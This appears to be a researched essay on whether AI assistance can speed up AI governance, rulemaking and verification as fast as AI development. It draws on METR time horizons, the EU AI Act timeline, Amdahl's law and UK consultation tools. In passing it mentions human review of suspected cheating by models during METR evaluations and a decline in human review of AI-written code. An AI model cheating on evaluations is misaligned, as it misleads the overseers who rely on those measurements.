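# Whether AI assistance could speed up governance and verification as fast as AI development

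## AI development and AI governance: what each involves and how fast each moves

AI governance consists of the laws, treaties, voluntary commitments and testing practices through which societies try to control how people build and use AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six institutional forms of governance, including the European Union's AI Act (a comprehensive regulation), the UK government institute that tests models before their release, treaty-based inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and AI companies' promises about their own conduct. AI development is the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. A few companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do most of the work on the most advanced systems.

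AI governance moves more slowly than AI development, and people who work on technology policy worried about this gap long before the current generation of AI. A newer idea is that AI might narrow the gap, because systems that help engineers build the next systems might also help officials draft rules, test models and monitor compliance with treaties. How much it could help depends on what each activity involves and how long it takes now.

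### The pacing problem

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" to describe how law and regulation tend to change more slowly than the technology they govern. The Brennan Center's *Congress Must Keep Pace with AI* (2024) credits the term to the legal scholar Gary Marchant and says the gap keeps growing because technology often advances exponentially while institutions, by default, change linearly. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) traces the idea back to David Collingridge, whose 1980 work described a dilemma of control. Early on, regulators can still change a technology's course but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, industry and the public depend on the technology, and changing it is very expensive.

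These accounts imply different remedies. If the only problem is that law is slow, faster law is a plain gain. If Collingridge is right, a rule that comes early may also be a bad one, so it matters how easily legislators can correct it. In *The closing window for AI governance*, the Centre for Future Generations makes both complaints about the AI Act, saying that it took over three years to pass and that it may prove premature and hard to amend.

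The claim that the gap must widen is stronger than the claim that law lags behind technology. The Brennan Center cites three aggravating factors from the policy analyst Adam Thierer: technology evolves at an accelerating rate, the public adopts it more eagerly, and political systems lose their ability to adapt. Only the last concerns institutions, and the "straight line" along which they supposedly move is a figure of speech. Lawmaking has no agreed unit of output, although one can measure how long particular decisions took. The same essay cites Marci Harris, co-founder of the POPVOX Foundation, who distinguishes between Congress falling behind the outside world, behind the executive branch, and in its own adoption of modern tools. Her distinction bears more directly on AI assistance.

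### How fast AI capabilities improve

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. At OpenAI, coding agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step programming work) launch and monitor training runs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March, with people still central to the process. At Anthropic, benchmark scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of AI, according to a study by the testing non-profit METR, summarised in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express).

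METR also produces the best-known measure of the overall pace, the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

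p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the probability of success, t the human time for the task, b the steepness of the curve and h the 50% horizon. When t equals h, p is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster. The human times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project. The model's even chance of success is an average across tasks of about that length, not its chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

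Estimates of how long horizons take to double have shortened. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019 and a possible acceleration from 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 89 days using data since 2024. METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements that March, and later estimates cluster around four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives that figure. Over one year, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3, a four-month doubling time by 8 and an 89-day doubling time by 17.

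METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite on its tracker. It added this warning in May 2026, along with its entry for Claude Mythos Preview. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's next update, came out in November, and its full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It also reports that models did worse where the work called for judgment, falling short of people at scoring philosophical arguments and designing no evaluations that METR's staff found useful.

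Independent statisticians have reanalysed the older data. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through to the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested and could change the doubling time too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier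 than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains, so a steady doubling time need not mean steady progress in ability.

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work than the benchmarks do, and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's own figures fit the first claim. If agents succeed on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones, their 50% horizon on actual research is a few hours at most. The figures give less support to the second claim, because the same success rates at least doubled in seven months.

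A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many benchmarks instead of using task lengths. The research organisation Epoch AI, which produces the index, assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025). The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the pace rose from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 after. Some of this acceleration may be narrow, since Epoch AI found it concentrated in programming and mathematics. The newest score is above the trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174 against a previous record of 169, but they caution that it is "just one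 data point".

Four months is a reasonable estimate of how long AI time horizons take to double on cleanly scored software tasks. That rate may not hold for messier work, which makes up most research and nearly all government work.

### The governance cycle

Governance has no equivalent curve, so it helps to break it into steps. A governance cycle starts when someone notices a change in AI and ends when a rule is in force and someone checks compliance with it.

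| Stage | The work | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Observing a new capability or a new harm | Developers, government AI institutes, independent testers, academics, journalists |
| Analysing | Working out what the change means and drafting options | Civil servants, regulators' technical staff, parliamentary researchers |
| Deciding | Settling what the rule will say | Ministers, legislators, agency heads, treaty negotiators |
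| Authorising | Giving the decision legal force | Parliaments by vote, heads of state by signature |
| Implementing | Turning the text into practice | Regulators who write guidance, standards bodies, companies |
| Checking | Finding out whether those bound by the rule obey it | Regulators, auditors, inspectors, courts |

In practice the stages overlap, and checking often leads straight back to noticing. The division still matters because the stages need different people and different kinds of work.

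A *threshold* is a measured value above which duties apply. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and it places extra duties on the model's developer. *Evaluation* means testing an AI system to find out what it can do and how it behaves. For example, METR's time-horizon measurement involves roughly 1,000 runs that should in theory take a day, but with breakdowns, repairs and human review of suspected cheating, the whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

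*Monitoring* is different from *verification*. The IAEA monitors nuclear sites by collecting camera footage, checking seals and reviewing the operators' accounts of their material. It verifies when it concludes from such data, to a standard that other states accept, that a country has not diverted material to weapons. Even continuous monitoring can leave verification unsettled if the data are incomplete or the other parties distrust them. For AI companies, even access to the data is uncertain. Outside testers' access depends on company policies, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), and after four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the company redacted the most important evidence from their report.

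*Ratification* is the domestic approval by which a state agrees to be bound by a treaty it has signed. Authorising deserves its own stage because a state can sign a treaty without ratifying it. President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, but the US Senate voted it down in October 1999, and the United States has never ratified it.

### The EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement

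The EU's AI Act is the largest AI law with known dates for nearly every stage. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models by demanding documents, testing models itself and fining their developers.

| Step | Dates | Length | Stage of the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the Commission's proposal to the European Parliament's negotiating position | 21 April 2021 to 14 June 2023 | 26 months | Analysing, deciding |
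| Negotiation between Parliament and the Council of member states | 14 June to 9 December 2023 | 6 months | Deciding |
| Legal and linguistic revision, final votes | 9 December 2023 to 21 May 2024 | 5 months | Authorising |
| Signature, publication, entry into force | 21 May to 1 August 2024 | 2 months | Authorising |
| Wait until duties on general-purpose models apply | 1 August 2024 to 2 August 2025 | 12 months | Implementing |
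| Wait until the Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2025 to 2 August 2026 | 12 months | Implementing |

The total is about 63 months. It excludes the time spent noticing the problem and doing early analysis, which had already produced a Commission white paper in February 2020. It also ends before full checking, because developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

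Legislators spent half of the time settling the text of the EU's AI Act, and AI changed while they worked. The 2021 proposal classified AI systems by their intended use and had no rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later. The Council and the Parliament each added rules for these models to their positions, and the compute threshold was added only in the final negotiations. The slow process had one advantage, since a law adopted in 2022 would have missed the systems that now matter most.

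The last 24 months, by contrast, were the legislators' choice, partly to give companies time to prepare and partly to give the Commission time to staff its new AI Office and publish a code of practice for developers. The code was due by 2 May 2025 but came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect.

During those 24 months, the highest score on Epoch AI's index rose from 130 to about 162, a gain more than one and a half times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Thirteen models set a new record, one every seven or eight weeks, though several led by less than the margin of error. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would have grown 64-fold over the same period.

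The AI Act may not be typical of governance as a whole, because it covers 27 countries and broke new ground. Narrower instruments can move faster. For example, the Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law. Delays can also grow after adoption, as they did when legislators postponed the Act's duties on high-risk systems. Still, the Act's 63 months provide a concrete timeline to compare with AI development. Some of those months were spent reading, comparing and redrafting text, which AI systems now do quickly. Other months were spent on negotiations between governments, votes, and waiting for dates that legislators had set deliberately. Would AI assistance shorten this timeline as much as it shortens the time companies take to build their models?

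## The symmetry argument and what "as fast" would require

An optimistic answer rests on the symmetry argument, the claim that AI able to accelerate AI development can accelerate the governance of AI by a similar factor. The argument has four premises:

1. AI speeds up AI development because much of that work is cognitive labour, such as writing code, planning experiments and interpreting results.
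2. Governance and verification consist largely of similar labour. Officials read, compare and draft texts, test models and review monitoring data.
3. Those who govern can use comparable AI systems at about the same time as developers.
4. The steps that AI cannot shorten do not dominate the total time.

These premises could support a weak conclusion, that governance becomes faster than it was, or a strong one, that governance keeps pace with AI development. The weak conclusion requires very little. It holds if a year-old model saves a regulator two weeks of reading. The strong conclusion requires all four premises, with numbers in place of words like "similar", "comparable" and "dominate".

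Calling the work "similar" also overlooks a difference in how quickly people can test it. Developers can use automated tests to find out within minutes whether code works. There is no such test for a draft regulation, whose faults may appear only after companies try to comply with it.

### Amdahl's law and the lag in doublings

Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, observed in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The same arithmetic applies to any process in which some steps get faster and others do not:

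S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

S, the speed-up factor for the whole process, is the time the process took without AI assistance divided by the time it takes with AI assistance. The share of the original time spent on work AI can accelerate is p, and s is the factor by which AI accelerates that work. The remaining share, 1 − p, consists of steps that take as long as before. If these steps are serial, meaning each must finish before the next can begin, they set a minimum duration for the whole process. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and S approaches its upper limit, 1/(1 − p).

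In an invented example, a governance cycle takes 24 months, with 10 for analysis and 14 for consultation and approval. If AI makes the analysis ten times as fast, the analysis takes one month and the cycle takes 15, so S is 24/15, or 1.6. Even instant analysis would leave the 14 months of consultation and approval, so faster analysis alone cannot raise S above 24/14, or about 1.71.

Whether a factor of 1.6 is enough depends on how fast AI develops in the meantime. One can count the lag in capability doublings:

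L = T / D

T is the length of the governance cycle, D is the time AI capabilities take to double (measured by time horizons, for instance), and L is the number of doublings that occur during one cycle. If AI speeds up governance by a factor S_g and development by a factor S_d, then T becomes T/S_g, D becomes D/S_d, and the new lag is

L′ = L × (S_d / S_g)

The lag grows whenever S_d is larger than S_g, even if governance has become much faster. The table continues the example, starting from a doubling time of four months.

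| Illustrative case | Governance cycle | Doubling time | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistance | 24 months | 4 months | 6 doublings |
| Analysis ten times as fast, development unchanged | 15 months | 4 months | 3.75 doublings |
| Analysis ten times as fast, development twice as fast | 15 months | 2 months | 7.5 doublings |
| Instant analysis, development twice as fast | 14 months | 2 months | 7 doublings |

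When AI development doubles its pace, officials finish nine months sooner than before but end up further behind, because the time horizon doubles 7.5 times while they work instead of six. It grows by a factor of about 180 rather than 64. In this case, the weak conclusion that AI assistance speeds up governance is true, but the strong conclusion that it speeds up governance as much as AI development is false.

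Since S_g cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), governance can match development only if the steps that AI does not shorten take up no more than 1/S_d of the original cycle. That limit is half the cycle if development doubles its pace and a tenth if it becomes ten times as fast. These limits assume instant analysis, so the real ones are tighter. In the illustration, consultation and approval take up 58% of the cycle, so governance falls behind if development speeds up by a factor of more than 1.71.

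AI development may already have sped up by more than that. When time horizons doubled every seven months, a 24-month cycle spanned 3.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, even the AI-assisted 15-month cycle spans 3.75, so tenfold faster analysis would not quite make up for the acceleration of the past few years, whatever its causes.

The length of the fixed steps is partly a choice, as it was for the AI Act's 24 months of waiting periods. Legislators can set earlier dates or run stages in parallel without any help from AI, which cannot itself change a date set by law. Amdahl's law describes how much AI assistance can speed up a given procedure, but it doesn't address whether the procedure should change.

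Compute thresholds and tests for dangerous abilities go out of date as capabilities double, but a duty to report serious incidents or admit inspectors changes much less. For such duties, the lag in months is the better measure, and the weak conclusion may be all that governments need.

### Asymmetric acceleration

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. If every historical process sped up by the same factor, they point out, history would take the same course, only sooner. The strong form of the symmetry argument assumes this uniform speedup. MacAskill and Moorhouse instead expect "asymmetric acceleration", in which technology speeds up while people still think, learn and deal with one another at their old speed and many institutions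 keep to rigid schedules.

They illustrate it with a thought experiment in which technology changes as much between 1925 and 2025 as it really did, but everyone is awake for only one hour and 40 minutes a day. That is about a tenth of the usual waking day, so people have a tenth of the time to take in each invention and decide what to do about it. In a companion example, all events run ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

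The people in this thought experiment have no AI to help them. A defender of the symmetry argument could give each of them an AI staff that works through the other 22 hours, so they wake to a finished analysis and a short list of options. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers might help significantly, but they think human brains and institutional timetables would still limit good decisions. The disagreement is therefore about p, the share of the work that someone else can do in advance. That share is small in a nuclear crisis, where the leaders' own judgment takes up most of the time, but it could be large when a technical threshold is being revised.

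### Leaving problems to later AI

A view closely related to the symmetry argument is that people need not work on most of these problems now, because "aligned superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people that reliably does what they intend) can deal with whatever remains once it exists. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree in some cases. For example, if AI will soon transform drug discovery, searching manually for more drug candidates today would bring little lasting benefit. But they give several reasons why other work cannot wait.

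A problem may arrive before AI that could manage it. A group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country or an AI company, and a more capable system built later would not help, because the same group would control it. Early decisions also set precedents that can last. States are working out norms on autonomous weapons now, and the last significant international agreement on outer space has barely changed in nearly 60 years.

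MacAskill and Moorhouse's point about time lags is the most relevant to the pace of governance. States can take years to negotiate a treaty or found an institution, and superintelligence would not necessarily make this much faster. Political leaders also serve terms of several years, and they need background knowledge before a crisis starts. By the same logic as Amdahl's law, if the slow steps take as long as before, the only way to finish earlier is to start earlier. But MacAskill and Moorhouse assert these lags without measuring them, and the word "necessarily" leaves open the possibility that AI could shorten some of them.

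Another serious problem for the symmetry argument is that it treats governance as a quantity of work to finish and overlooks that the parties' willingness to agree can disappear. Before anyone knows who will lead in AI, the United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one of them has won, it no longer has a reason to share, so even a perfect agreement drafted by an AI negotiating assistant a month later would come too late.

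MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that early work affects when officials get AI help and whether they use it. In 2025, they wrote, American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the most powerful publicly available models because of procurement rules and worries about confidentiality. Governments can remove such obstacles in advance. They can also favour tools that reduce risk over those that create it, a policy called differential acceleration. The premise that regulators will have comparable systems at about the same time therefore depends partly on what governments do beforehand.

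### Serial steps in AI development

AI development also has serial steps. Developers must wait for a training run to end before they can test the finished model. Researchers often wait days for an experiment's results before they know what to try next. Colleagues review code before it goes into use. Amdahl's law applies to AI development as well, so it is misleading to compare AI's effect on a programmer's typing speed with its effect on a whole legislative process.

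Suppose, again with invented numbers, that researchers' own work accounts for half the time needed to double AI capabilities, and that AI makes this work four times as fast. Development then speeds up by a factor of 1.6, the same as the governance cycle with tenfold faster analysis. The lag stays at six doublings, and the strong conclusion holds. The symmetry argument can therefore work in principle, but whether it does depends on how large the fixed steps are on each side and who can remove them.

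In software development, the part of AI work with the best data, large gains do shrink on the way to a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for sharing and managing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier and compared their later activity. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180% more commits (recorded changes to code), but worked on 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases.

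The comparison between commits and releases should leave out autonomous agents. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for these agents, which cannot release software directly. Without them, commits rose 140%, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 30% rise in releases. The gap is still wide, and it continues after release. New apps became more common in several large app stores, but people's total use of new apps did not rise.

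Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a "weak-link" model, in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between these inputs, which measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other, is 0.25. At zero, the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, as Amdahl's law assumes for the steps of a process. At 0.25 there is a little flexibility, but even unlimited automation of the earlier stage yields only a finite gain. They acknowledge that the estimate comes from software and may not apply to other fields.

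*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pressure on human reviewers at a single company, and one way of relieving it. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software firm told engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues review) they completed. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times the baseline.

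AI accounts for only part of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of co-workers in the same months, and their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave increases of roughly 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, although these methods probably understate an effect that grows with use. Conditions at the firm were also favourable, since it already supported AI and set no limits on its use. Its engineers took ten months to reach the target, and the gains were concentrated in newer code. The estimated increase in code begun before 2022 was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero.

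Meanwhile, the number of pull requests tripled but the number of reviewers grew only by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that reviewers approved without comment stayed at about half. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the reversal rate would not show slower harm, such as code that nobody understands well enough to maintain.

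Public code from AI developers shows signs of the same shift. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations and found that human review declines as evidence of automation increases. Humans reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, so the decline seems to come mainly from a few very active contributors. It does not show that AI developers in general have stopped reviewing AI-written code.

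A company can speed up human review by handing much of it to software without anyone's permission, but a parliament cannot hand over its votes, because its own approval is what gives a law its force. Developers can also reduce other obstacles by spending money. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, and more chips allow more experiments to run at once. Better AI also brings in revenue that companies use to buy more chips, while a regulator's budget does not grow when the models it oversees improve. So even if fixed steps took the same share of time in development and governance today, developers would have more ways to shorten theirs.

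AI development still faces obstacles of its own. Cunningham and colleagues point to computing power for experiments as a possible bottleneck, citing an estimate that experiments and other preparatory work used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. If each unit of research labour needs a fixed amount of computing, the supply of chips will limit how much cheap AI researchers can speed up development, much as the need for votes limits how much faster drafting can speed up legislation. The one attempt they cite to measure how far labour can replace computing in AI research was inconclusive.

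### How much AI speeds up AI development now

The figures for AI research itself vary widely, and many are self-reported. Cunningham and colleagues collect several. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's researchers estimated a gain of about 4 times, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are the weakest measure of progress among these, since Demirer and colleagues found that they rose about 17-fold while releases rose by 30%.

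Gains for individual researchers also exceed the gain in research as a whole, because labour is only one of its inputs. In its July 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers and did not cross the company's threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". Anthropic was assessing its own product, so the METR study of Anthropic is more independent. It put the rise in benchmark scores at about 1.9 times its earlier pace, which suggests a larger effect than one might expect given that the company had ruled out "dramatic" acceleration. About two is a reasonable upper estimate of the present effect on overall pace, so the illustration's doubling of development speed is not far-fetched.

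How the factor will change matters as much as its current value. AI that improves AI research could lead to better AI, which improves research further. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI capabilities advance ever faster without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. In simplified form, their condition is

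r × e × c > 1

where r is the return to research, meaning the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort. The term e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and c is the number of index points that come with each proportional unit of algorithmic efficiency. (An algorithm is more efficient if it needs less computing for the same result.) From existing data they put r at about 1 and c at about 6.5. The loop then sustains itself if e exceeds 1/6.5, so that one extra index point must raise research productivity by about 15%.

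To estimate the actual figure, they take the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported and spread it over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives about 9% per point. The fourfold gain is probably too high, so the true average is probably lower. On these numbers the loop is too weak to sustain itself, although they think it is getting stronger. The calculation is rough because the value of r comes from a period before coding agents were widely used, and an average over 16 points is weak evidence of the latest point's effect.

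A loop below the threshold can still speed up development, and the lag condition compares speeds regardless of their cause. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a different model to make the related point that progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate. In that model, progress amplifies itself if the effects of a small improvement grow, rather than fade, from one development cycle to the next.

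The strong conclusion depends largely on whether the effects fade or grow. If they fade, S_d levels off, and governments could match it by cutting their fixed steps to a small enough share. If they grow, S_d keeps rising while the fixed steps hold S_g below 1/(1 − p), so governance would eventually fall behind even if its analysts worked instantly. Growth could still stop early, since Cunningham and colleagues expect some accelerations to end once AI has exhausted the easiest improvements.

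Governments can also affect the pace of development directly. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and they list political barriers among the reasons a self-sustaining acceleration might not happen. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest mandatory testing before release as one sensible rule that would also slow the fastest period of change. In the lag formula, such measures lengthen D instead of shortening T, so they would let governance keep pace without relying on the symmetry argument.

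The two speed-up factors may also diverge because AI may improve faster at some tasks than at others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, especially in software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. AI could then become much better at building AI while improving more slowly at weighing conflicting evidence, anticipating how companies will respond to a rule, or judging whether a state has explained a discrepancy honestly. Regulators could therefore gain less than developers from the same models, even if both got them at the same time.

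## Regulatory analysis, rule drafting and the revision of thresholds

Rule-making should be a favourable test of the second premise, that governance consists largely of the same kind of labour as AI development. Officials who make rules work mainly with text, which language models read and write quickly. US federal regulations are a useful example because standing rules set the length of several steps. The table lists the waits for significant regulations.

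| Step | The work | Waits that US rules impose |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence review | Collecting studies, data and existing law | None |
| Impact analysis | Estimating costs and benefits | None |
| Draft | Writing the rule and the preamble that justifies it | White House review of up to 90 days |
| Public comment | Publishing the draft and waiting for replies | Usually at least 60 days |
| Response | Answering significant comments and revising the text | Second White House review of up to 90 days |
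| Adoption | Signing and publishing the final rule | At least 30 days before it takes effect |
| Court review | Defending the rule if someone sues | None |

The waits add up to about nine months if the White House takes all the time it is allowed. AI does not shorten them, so any time saved has to come from the work in the middle column.

### Evidence, impact analysis and drafting

Governments have used AI to search existing law as part of evidence review. The UK Cabinet Office and the Prime Minister's office built a tool that finds duties to report or consult across the statute book. *Government Departments* (Hermer, 2026), a written answer to Parliament, reported very high accuracy on a small test set, but added that the tool does not indicate whether a duty is useful, which officials still have to decide.

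In a more ambitious project, Ohio began using AI in 2020 to revise its whole administrative code, according to *AI-Generated Law* (2025) by the security technologist Bruce Schneier. Jon Husted, then lieutenant governor, claims that the project removed 2.2 million words of unnecessary regulation. Even if he is right, the word count doesn't show how much AI sped up the work, because it doesn't measure how long the review took or how long it would have taken without AI.

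AI could save a lot of time in impact analysis. US agencies must write an environmental impact statement before major federal actions, and in 2014 the Government Accountability Office put the average time at 1,675 days (more than four and a half years). *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites this figure and suggests that regulators' AI systems could draft many versions of a rule while companies' systems reply with the likely effects of each. The paper reports no trial of this idea. The nearest measured result is for a simpler task, turning planning documents into digital records. In *Insights*, a collection of evaluations and articles, the UK government's Incubator for AI estimates that its Extract tool roughly halves the time local authorities spend on this task. Officials must still review and correct each record.

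The boldest claims are about drafting. In April 2025, Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that the United Arab Emirates would use AI to speed up the issuing of legislation by "up to 70%". The speed-up factor would be 3.3 if he meant that a law would take 70% less time, or 1.7 if he meant 70% more laws in the same time. The figure was a target he set before the work began.

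The US Department of Transportation has also set targets for writing regulations with AI. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department planned to use Google's Gemini. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule should go from idea to White House review in 30 days. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. He then had it produce a sample notice, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the rule itself, which would enter the Code of Federal Regulations. The department had also used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished at the time of the report. ProPublica reported no measured savings.

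Staff cuts will make it harder to measure how much time AI saves, because AI may have to make up for the lost staff before it speeds anything up. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes an administration turning to AI because it wants to rescind many regulations while shrinking the federal workforce. According to ProPublica, the Department of Transportation had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers.

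British practice is more cautious. In *Cabinet Office*, a ministerial answer to Parliament, Thomas-Symonds (2026) said that officials who draft legislation mostly use AI to check and critique their drafts, and that a lead human drafter remains responsible for each one. In *Treasury*, Rigby (2026) said that the Treasury does not use AI to draft legislation. AI does help with some supporting documents. UKAuthority described an early version of Lex, a government tool that generates explanatory notes for bills, and New Zealand's drafting office has tested similar software.

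AI may turn out to be more valuable for checking laws than for drafting them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, reports that a member of the public used an AI tool to find an error in a gambling law that was costing Estonia about €2 million a month in tax. Finding the error before the vote would have spared parliament a second round of legislation, a saving that measures of drafting speed would not capture.

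### Public comments

The best measurements come from the stage after officials publish a draft or a set of questions for public comment. UK government bodies run about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Traditionally, analysts read a sample to find recurring themes, then read the rest and mark which themes each response mentions. Language models can now do both steps, with officials reviewing the list of themes in between.

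The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports the largest estimated saving, 50% to 70% of the total cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation, which is a speed-up factor of 2 to 3.3. The department built the tool with the Alan Turing Institute and made the estimate itself. Sorting responses by hand typically takes more than half of a consultation's budget, so a saving this large implies that little of the sorting work remains. People still review the themes, manage the project and write the report.

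The department measured accuracy with an F1 score, which is 1 for perfect agreement and falls when the software assigns a wrong theme or misses a right one. The tool scored 0.75 when it and human analysts worked separately, and 0.93 when officials started from its answers and corrected them. The two tests used different questions, and people are also more likely to accept a plausible answer if they see it first, so 0.75 is the safer figure. A score of 1 is unrealistic because analysts disagree among themselves. Where the department could compare the two kinds of agreement, the tool generally agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with one another.

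A second British tool, Consult, has had a larger test. In the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed the themes Consult assigned to 87,738 responses to questions about disability benefits. They left the themes unchanged for 73% of responses (F1 score 0.816). In a separate sample, two reviewers agreed exactly on 65% of responses (F1 score 0.710). The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process, but the comparison favours the software because every reviewer started from Consult's answer, and two people who edit the same answer separately will usually end up further from each other than from the original. Reviewers also added almost three times as many themes as they removed, which suggests that Consult tends to miss themes. The errors had little effect on the overall ranking, in which common themes moved by half a place on average.

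The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a 2025 review of the water industry in England and Wales in about two hours for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. In the disability evaluation the median check took 19 seconds, and *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* gives 23 seconds for an earlier Scottish consultation. At that pace, the experts could check about 4,000 responses in 22 hours, so they cannot have checked them all with care.

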